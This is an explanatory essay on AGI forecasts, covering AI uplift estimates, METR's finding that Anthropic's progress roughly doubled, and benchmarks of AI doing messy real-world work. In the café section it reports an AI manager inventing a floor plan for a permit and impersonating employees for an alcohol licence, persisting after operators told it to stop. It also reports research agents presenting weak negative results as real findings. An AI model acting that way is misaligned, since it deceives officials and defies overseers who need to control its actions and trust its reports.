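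In August the group added two other ways to place the milestone. One uses revenue, which at the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the group prefers, uses uplift, meaning how many times faster people work with AI than without it.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found striking. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

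The model also leaves out AI that helps to design and make chips, which could shorten the later stages. In the model, training data improves as fast as methods do, and Lifland suspects that this assumption makes the dates too early.

### A forecast with one formula

The group also offers a simple version that anyone can work out by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so (uplift − 1) measures the extra speed. The simple version assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. If it doubles every d months, then

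wait = d × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

where u is the uplift today and U is the uplift that an automated coder would give. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's values were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an automated coder at 20. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The present uplift matters a great deal, and the evidence for it is poor. The table changes only that number.

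| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study of programmers | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.7 | Private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research | 24 months | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | 13 months | September 2027 |

METR's figures ran from 1.04 to 1.2, but METR considers them too low because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Greenblatt's estimate covers all research work, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

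The doubling time is just as important. With an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives a wait of 15 months, and a doubling time of ten months gives a wait of 42 months. The definition of an automated coder has less effect, since raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

Kokotajlo took the growth rate mainly from Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift in coding rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. Part of the jump came from Mythos, which was ahead of the long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. He settled on five months because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

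If staff overstate AI's extra help by the same factor every time, the estimated growth rate is still right. But people may exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic, and then the real doubling time would be longer than the estimate.

### How much faster do researchers really work?

By October 2026, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported had reached 12. According to *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), the figure comes from informal Slack polls that people answered by choosing an emoji. If the figure were right, the simple formula would put the automated coder only about four months away.

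METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) also criticised the sample size and framing of a more formal survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and pointed to its own earlier research on how badly people judge their productivity gains from AI.

Tadepalli's experience shows how people could overstate AI's effect on their productivity without meaning to. He wrote a review of a METR report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speedup. But that was a short stretch of work well suited to AI, so it doesn't represent a typical month. The wording of the question may also inflate the answers, since someone willing to report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

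Counting what people produce avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Coding is also only part of research, but Kwa (2026), one of the researchers behind METR's time horizons, infers that AI more than doubles a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

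OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep its best AI instead of going back to an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its people. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply an uplift of only about 1.3.

Converting a loss of staff into an equivalent AI speedup depends on how much an extra colleague adds. Tadepalli's figures fit a rule in which doubling everyone's speed raises output as much as quadrupling the staff, because large teams duplicate work and wait for each other. Under this rule, a team that loses 40% of its people keeps √0.6, or 77%, of its output, so AI that makes up for the loss must make everyone 1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.3 times as fast. AI that makes everyone seven times as fast is worth 49 times as many people, which implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. Tadepalli doubts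 that the researchers would agree.

OpenAI's question compares the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which already helped with research, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast, a further uplift of 1.3 would bring the total to about 2. People may also be reluctant to say they would trade away their colleagues. The answers are good evidence against an uplift of 12, but they don't show that the true figure is as low as 1.3.

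### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment that tried to measure the pace of progress directly. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied the company's data on training compute, staffing and model scores, including scores for unreleased models.

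METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were close to 1.3 times or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

That result depends on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests the figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

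METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The public can't check the 80%, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for the feedback loop. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR's own staff disagreed about some of the conclusions.

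The finding covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Progress on messy tasks, which have unclear goals and slow or ambiguous feedback, may not have sped up as much. METR found that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers see early signs that it soon might. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back.

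Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to look fast. In its public report in August, however, it claimed less than METR did, saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

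### How a doubled pace became a forecast of 2027

Lifland and colleagues responded within a week. They calculate that METR's findings imply an overall speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. A simple way to approximate this is to raise the increase in pace to the power of 0.8. If the pace has doubled, this gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. If it has instead risen by a factor of 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's range, the result is about 1.2 or 2.4.

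Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires an uplift for researchers of much more than 1.7. Cotra explains why with the example of a doubling. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods. If methods supply half to two thirds of progress, and the part from compute continues as before, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a slightly wider range, 2 to 3, because AI may not be responsible for all of the speed-up. Under the square-root rule, researchers must then work 4 to 9 times as fast. They have also been using up easy ideas faster than before for months, so the uplift needed today may be about 10.

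Cotra notes that this estimate of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in a poll. But the match doesn't confirm either number, because the poll is unreliable and the estimate depends on how much the experiments' compute has grown.

The speed-up surprised the forecasters. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of an overall speed-up of at least 1.7x by November was less than 4%. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, though Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5x some weeks before METR's report.

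Lifland and colleagues then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
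| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software feedback sustains itself | 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

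These six methods do not give independent forecasts. Most use data about Anthropic, and several assume that a trend observed for less than a year will continue. The earliest date comes from discarding more than 96% of the model's simulations. When the group also required the remaining simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

A surprising observation can mean that the model is wrong or that the observation is. Suppose someone fully trusted the August model's 4% and thought METR's findings ten times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The chance that it is real would then be

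(0.04 × 10) ÷ (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 29%

Lifland and colleagues instead treat the miss mainly as a fault in their model, which is reasonable because the model was new and other evidence also pointed to faster progress. They have several possible explanations but no firm conclusion. Their dates also depend on the accuracy of METR's estimate, most of which outsiders can't inspect.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz, who also thinks progress is accelerating, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

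The forecast depends more on whether the speed-up keeps growing than on its present size. The table shows how much progress the year from November 2026 would bring, measured in months at the old pace. In the last row, the trend between the group's figures of 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November continues, so the extra speed from AI doubles every 3.3 months.

| Speed-up from AI | Progress in the next 12 months |
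|---|---|
| Stays at 1.1 | 13 months |
| Stays at 1.7 | 20 months |
| Starts at 1.7 and keeps growing | 50 months |

If the speedup stayed at 1.7 times, someone who thought AGI was ten years away would now expect it in about six. Fitting four years of progress into one would require the speedup to keep growing, and by enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Extra compute as a rival explanation

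METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but AI companies also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, now argues that compute for experiments probably also grew faster than usual, because a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. If this compute had grown to twice its usual level, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast even with no change in uplift.

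Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, divides the credit with a formula by Greenblatt:

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as fast and the company gives them K times as much compute, methods improve K times as fast. AI accounts for 55% of that acceleration and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration, so the speed-up from AI alone is 2^0.44, or about 1.4, instead of 1.7.

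Extra compute would also make METR's doubling easier to explain. The doubling requires methods to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to work five to seven times as fast to achieve this if compute stayed on its old trend, but only 2.5 to 3 times as fast if compute grew in step with uplift. That lower range fits the evidence on uplift much better than the figure of 12 does.

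An uplift of 1.3, the figure Tadepalli draws from OpenAI's survey, would still be far too low to explain METR's doubling. He calculates that with no extra compute, it would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Even with matching compute, methods would improve only 1.3 times as fast. Anyone who believes that uplift at Anthropic is close to 1.3 therefore has to explain the doubling in some other way or conclude that METR measured the pace wrongly. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher, but not by much.

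Anthropic has not disclosed how much it increased its compute for experiments. The argument works best if the company could get extra chips without paying much more for each one. That seems unlikely given the chip shortage in 2026, and chips running experiments can't also be used for training or serving paying customers. If compute grew more slowly than uplift, AI deserves more than 44% of the credit.

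In a sense, AI also caused the extra compute, since the chips were worth buying only because researchers could use them. But it matters for a forecast which input produced the progress, because a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, whereas new chips take factories and years of planning. If compute for experiments stopped growing, a further tenfold uplift would make methods improve only 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. The feedback could continue for a while, but limits on chips and money would constrain it sooner than a forecast based on labour alone implies.

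Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind as evidence. If better internal AI were decisive, the companies with the best models should be increasing their lead. Six months earlier, Google's public models were well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and SemiAnalysis had argued that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory. DeepMind's Gemini 4 models have since caught up on many benchmarks, although its reported results on automating research are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic.

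This counts against the strongest version of the feedback argument, in which a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. It is weaker evidence against feedback in general, because Google has enormous computing resources and uses AI in its own research, so it could catch up even while AI speeds up all three companies. Tadepalli also accepts that Google's unreleased models are probably still behind.

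### From AI research to everything else

A superhuman AI researcher would not yet be AGI under most definitions. To lead to AGI, it would have to help build a system that also surpasses experts in law, medicine, management and every other intellectual field. The AI Futures Model treats this as further progress along the same path. Tadepalli observes that people who expect AGI much later often disagree with this, because they think AI will need data from outside AI research that takes a long time to collect. METR's assessment contains no evidence about this, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

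Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate. In mathematics, AI has been better at proving stated results than at inventing new theories. Mathematicians value the theories, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method improves its models, which it can test by experiment. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its main ingredient, attention, was already known, and one AI researcher thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that kept combining known ideas might find many such improvements.

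This is a strong argument for expecting AI to take over much of AI research, but a weaker one for expecting the same in other fields, because it relies on quick, cheap tests that most other work lacks. Patel answers that automated research would fit so many years of progress into one that AI would soon match the best experts in every field. That could happen if other fields need only better methods, but it could take much longer if they also need years of experience in real companies and hospitals.

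Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, makes the case for a faster transition. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a chance of about one in three that superintelligence will arrive within a year if nobody slows development. His main reason, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is that automation will rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of the labour going into AI research. Uplift surveys may miss part of this, because they cover how much faster today's researchers work, not what large numbers of better AI researchers could do.

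Christiano also argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could learn from experience so well that people would have little chance of competing with it. If he is right, the shortage of data from other fields would matter much less, because the system could learn an unfamiliar job after training. But the interview appeared six days before Tadepalli's first post, and in it Christiano does not answer the post's point about compute for experiments. A larger supply of AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas.

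Forecasters who have studied the feedback argument closely can accept much of it but disagree about the odds. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040.

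## Judging the step from test tasks to whole jobs

AI is well suited to AI research because researchers can often find out within hours whether an idea worked. Few other jobs provide such quick feedback. A manager who hires the wrong person may not notice for a year, and will never know how the other candidates would have done. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, and nobody knows how far those gains carry over to other work. This is a large part of why many experts who expect AI to surpass people at programming and mathematics still hesitate to put a date on AGI.

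### How AI learns from answers a computer can check

Companies now train their models partly with a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A typical version works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at one problem, for example 16 attempts to repair a faulty program.
2. A computer checks each attempt, perhaps by running the program's tests, and gives it 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
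3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make the steps in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

The model learns only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each attempt has a chance p of success, a group of n attempts contains both results with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 99.7% if the model succeeds 30% of the time, but only 15% if it succeeds 1% of the time. The model therefore learns very little from a task far beyond its ability, unless the computer can also reward partial progress. Programming tasks often allow this, because a half-finished program may already pass some of its tests.

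Wiblin calls the amount of such information "feedback density", and reports that METR and others have found it to be the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest. AI is also strong in programming because programmers are expensive, which creates a large market for AI that can do their work, and because AI companies want to automate their own research. Some of AI's weakness in other fields may just mean that companies haven't tried as hard there.

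Running a café gives a model much less to learn from than programming does. One attempt takes months, whereas an AI company can run thousands of programming attempts at once. Each attempt at running a café also involves hundreds of decisions, and the final bank balance doesn't show which of them helped.

Luck also hides the effect of good decisions. Suppose a better way of choosing suppliers raises a café's chance of making a profit in its first year from 30% to 35%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,400 cafés using the new method and 1,400 using the old one. Even a good manager never sees that many cafés, so people rely on a few examples and a general understanding of how customers and suppliers behave. Many sceptics think AI lacks this ability.

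A company could instead have a person or another model grade the AI's decisions as it makes them. That gives faster feedback, but the AI may learn to make decisions that look good to the grader.

### From set tasks to a real café

Several groups have tried to measure how well AI does at work that is closer to a real job. The table lists their tests from least to most realistic, with results as of early July 2026.

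| Test | What the AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | Graders prefer the human's work less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine with $500 | About $10,000 at the end |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of office work, from thousands of files | Everything right in about 3% of tasks |
| AI Village | Real projects, such as raising money or organising an event | $2,000 for charity; 23 people at an event |
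| Andon Labs' shop, San Francisco | Manage a real shop | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months |
| Andon Labs' café, Stockholm | Manage a real café | Bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |

**GDPval** is a test OpenAI built with experienced professionals, from estate agents to financial advisers. When it came out in September 2025, the best models' work beat the professionals' about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders almost always preferred the work of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. People graded the original answers and AI models grade the newer ones, which may favour the AI's work. But less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the human work, so Wiblin is confident that the models have at least improved a lot.

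AI can therefore do many of the tasks in a desk job once somebody has separated them out and written clear instructions. GDPval doesn't measure whether AI can decide which tasks need doing.

In **Vending-Bench 2**, a simulation, the AI itself chooses its stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. A year ago, models finished with about $1,000. They now finish with about $10,000, but the test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The best strategy is apparently to talk suppliers down until the stock is almost free and then sell only high-margin items, such as family-size bags of Doritos, but models rarely work this out.

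The score is an imperfect measure of business skill. Ruthless tactics pay well in the simulation, and some recent models earn less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically. The human figure is an estimate by the test's creators.

Each task in **AA-Briefcase** represents a month of work in a field such as product management, with conflicting demands from different people. Claude Fable 5 leads, but it completes everything in a task only about 3% of the time. This measure is strict, because a model can meet most of a task's requirements and still not complete the task. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 in 3% of tasks. At 95% for each requirement, it would meet all 20 in 36% of tasks, so the score could rise very suddenly.

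**The AI Village** gives groups of models real assignments and lets the public watch. Besides raising money for charity and organizing an event in a San Francisco park, the models have sold $200 worth of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. Early models got stuck because of their own false beliefs about the setup, and people had to help them. Newer ones need less help but spend too much time planning. The projects and the technical setup have changed too often for the results to show a reliable trend.

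Andon Labs has put AI in charge of a shop and a café that are open to the public. The café, in Stockholm, is run by an AI manager called Mona. It arranged electricity and broadband and hired two baristas, whom it supervises over the messaging service Slack. It usually orders enough food and coffee, but sometimes it misses the order deadline and the café has none. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no way to cook them. It made up a floor plan when applying for outdoor seating, and posed as an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence. When its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

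The café took in $10,378 in sales but lost about $8,000 a month, so its remaining $2,000 would have lasted about another week. The San Francisco shop lost about $10,000 a month, mostly to rent. Its AI manager, Luna, handles daily operations fairly well but does almost no long-term planning.

Neither business has a comparison group. Most new cafés started by people also close within a few years, and the first months include one-off costs, so the losses don't show that a typical human manager would have done better. Mona's behaviour is stronger evidence, because few human managers would invent a floor plan or impersonate a colleague twice.

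### Newer tests of judgement

Two newer projects test AI on open-ended research, which is messy but easier to study than a café.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions from two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public, so it couldn't look up the answers. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and full internet access to produce a publishable paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

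They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed research directions close to those the authors had followed. But the agents dropped those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

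Lack of feedback doesn't fully explain this. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none was accepted. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they might have preferred their own approach. A more serious problem is that the authors had worked on these questions for months, while the agents had six days. A skilled researcher new to the topic might also have failed to write a publishable paper in that time, but would probably have used the whole budget.

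METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models of the same generation can complete 27-hour programming tasks half the time.

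AI does better on messy practical projects that have a clear finish. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable human intervention, and at one point lost track of where it had stored some of its credentials. The project involved real forms and software, but the agent could check whether it had succeeded by seeing whether Apple had published the app.

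### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but slowly, because people and organisations have to change how they work.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) describes AI as a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and rejects the label of sceptic. He expects AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless something, such as AI that improves itself, breaks that pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it, because he thinks no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

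Narayanan argued in September that once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. People are left with the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to write down, such as noticing that a project is solving the wrong problem. He therefore expects that nothing would change suddenly even if AI did 100% of the tasks in most desk jobs.

Software is his main example. A year earlier, many people expected programmers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached roughly that point and still need programmers. They release software somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that their users are better off.

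Narayanan's argument would still hold if AI became excellent at every task that anyone could specify. He is on the team that ran the experiment with unpublished papers, and he accepts that AI might soon overcome the weaknesses the team found.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people will keep doing the work between tasks. Mona and Luna already do some of this work, although not very well. They decide what their businesses need, write their own instructions and deal with surprises. If later versions do it well, the human role Narayanan describes would shrink too.

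The argument also applies more to some forecasts than to others. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to do 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each desk job. If the work between tasks makes up less than a tenth of the total, a system could count as AGI while every office still needed people. Slow change in organisations delays the effects of AI, but it doesn't show that AI itself will improve slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

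### Missing abilities

Other sceptics think today's models lack something that more training of the same kind won't supply. They name different things:

- **A model of the world.** Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a system needs an internal model of how the world works, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan.
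- **Explicit reasoning.** Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to work together with systems that follow explicit rules, because on their own they reason unreliably.
- **Adapting to the unfamiliar.** François Chollet created the ARC-AGI benchmark, whose puzzles require a solver to work out a new rule from a few examples. In 2024 he said that the industry's focus on language models had set back AGI by five to ten years, as Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, recalls.
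- **Learning from few examples.** Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".
- **Learning on the job.** A new employee improves with every week of corrections and mistakes. A model's training ends before it starts work, so unless it keeps notes, it repeats the same mistakes.

The complaints of LeCun, Chollet and Sutskever overlap, because all three describe a system that needs far more experience than a person does to cope with something new. That would matter little in programming, where experience is easy to get, but a great deal in a café, where each lesson takes weeks.

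In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, which will make it much easier to try out new ideas. But he doesn't expect this to change the basic nature of the models. He thinks insiders who expect AI to outdo them at their own jobs see its engineering skills improving and assume its other skills will improve too.

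Many researchers shared these doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. Voss reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The reasons included diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data.

The question behind the 76% wasn't about dates, though people often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher could doubt that current methods will be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, and some respondents may not have counted reasoning models, which were only six months old at the time. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers expected AGI to need new ideas, but it came before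 the progress of the past 20 months.

### Agents that worked without the missing parts

The best reply to these sceptics is that AI agents became useful in late 2025, apparently without any of the missing abilities. That is strong evidence against the claim that agents could not do substantial work without a new kind of learning. It should also make people more careful about predicting what today's methods can't do.

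But the agents became useful for well-specified work, where programmers could describe what they wanted and check whether the program ran. Even newer models managed the café badly, which is evidence that the sceptics are partly right. The success of programming agents doesn't show whether progress without the missing abilities will continue until AI can do most jobs or stop short of the jobs that depend on experience.

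Wiblin is unsure himself. He thinks AI might lack crucial abilities, possibly quick learning in unfamiliar areas or original insight. Even so, during 2026 he brought his AGI forecast forward by about a year, and he counts AI's poor results on messy work as the only evidence from that year for a later date.

### What changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind

Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the best-known advocates of the view that models need to learn on the job. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rejected the common claim that today's models would transform the economy even if progress stopped. He argued that large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because it is hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of models that can't learn as people do, rather than because their managers were stubborn.

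Six months later, Patel (2025) sharpened this point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying an industry of suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel could not see why people who believed AGI was close would be enthusiastic about this, since a system that was about to learn like a person would not need to be taught Excel in advance.

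Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected it by 2030 and thought it could plausibly arrive in 2027. In his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he bases this change on AI's sudden success in mathematics and signs that AI is already speeding up AI research.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still thinks AI lacks the same abilities. He considers it worse than people at almost everything, and complains that a model able to solve famous mathematics problems can't edit his videos. But he has changed his mind about how the missing abilities will arrive. He used to think people would have to discover them, which could take many years. He now expects AI to automate AI research first, because that work is easy to check, and then to find better learning methods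 itself. On this view, AI can skip the slow process of learning each job separately.

Patel credits a reader named Cindy Wu with the objection that somebody has to define what counts as progress before AI can pursue it. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals such as "good judgement" into numbers that a model can't cheat.

Patel replies that several general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also points out that general methods spread beyond the problem they were built for. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, but both proved useful in many other fields.

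With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, he also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially, which did not require experts in law or medicine. If that continues, AI that is good only at AI research could keep improving models in every field.

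That is a fair answer for knowledge that people have written down, but it is less convincing for running a café. Nobody has recorded most of what a manager learns from a year of dealing with staff and suppliers, so there may be nothing to filter. Patel's argument depends on automated research producing a system that learns quickly from its own experience, as he expects. The sceptics' problem remains if the research instead produces a better version of today's models.

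Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that research alone can go that far. In a discussion Patel published on 27 November, Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about what AI could achieve if computing power and the supply of real-world data were fixed. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as slow learning to disappear quickly once AI does the research. Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports high confidence in that.

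People used to cite Erdil for the view that AGI was several decades away, but his median estimate for full automation is now 2040, and his short-term predictions are bold. By the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Beating any Steam game would be a good test of quick learning, because Steam sells thousands of games that no company has trained on. It would be a weaker test of messy work, since most games make it clear whether the player is winning.

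### Is the gap closing?

AI is improving at both clean and messy tasks. What matters for a forecast is which kind is improving faster, and the evidence conflicts.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their experiment with unpublished papers shows a large gap, but they ran it only once, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

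Some of Anthropic's figures point the other way. Wiblin reports that Claude's success rate on the company's harder, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months. The company also tested its Mythos model's judgement about research. The model proposed a better direction 64% of the time when Anthropic's researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. An AI judged which direction was better. All of these figures come from work close to programming.

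Scores from such different tests can't settle the matter, because a rise from $1,000 to $10,000 on Vending-Bench can't be compared with a rise from 40% to 95% on GDPval. Realistic tests also tend to be longer, and AI does worse on long tasks even when they are clean. Part of AI's apparent weakness at messy work could therefore be a weakness at long work, where it is improving quickly.

A better experiment would give AI the same work in two versions of equal length. For a café's monthly stock order, the clean version might supply past sales, a price list and a formula for profit. In the messy version, the AI would get a pile of invoices, two employees who disagree about what sells and a supplier who changes prices halfway through. Skilled people would do both versions under the same conditions. Researchers could then estimate separate time horizons for clean and messy work. They could repeat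 the test with every new generation of models, using new tasks so that companies couldn't train on them.

The table shows what such an experiment could reveal. As an example, it assumes that horizons for messy work are now 20 times shorter than the 27 hours METR measured on checkable tasks, or about 80 minutes. The horizon for clean work doubles every 3.6 months and reaches a working month in September 2027.

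| Messy horizon doubles every | Gap in September 2027 | Messy horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 9 times | Spring 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 20 times | End of 2028 |
| 7 months | 48 times | End of 2030 |

The three cases would be easy to tell apart within a year. Few other measurements this cheap could narrow the range of AGI forecasts as much.

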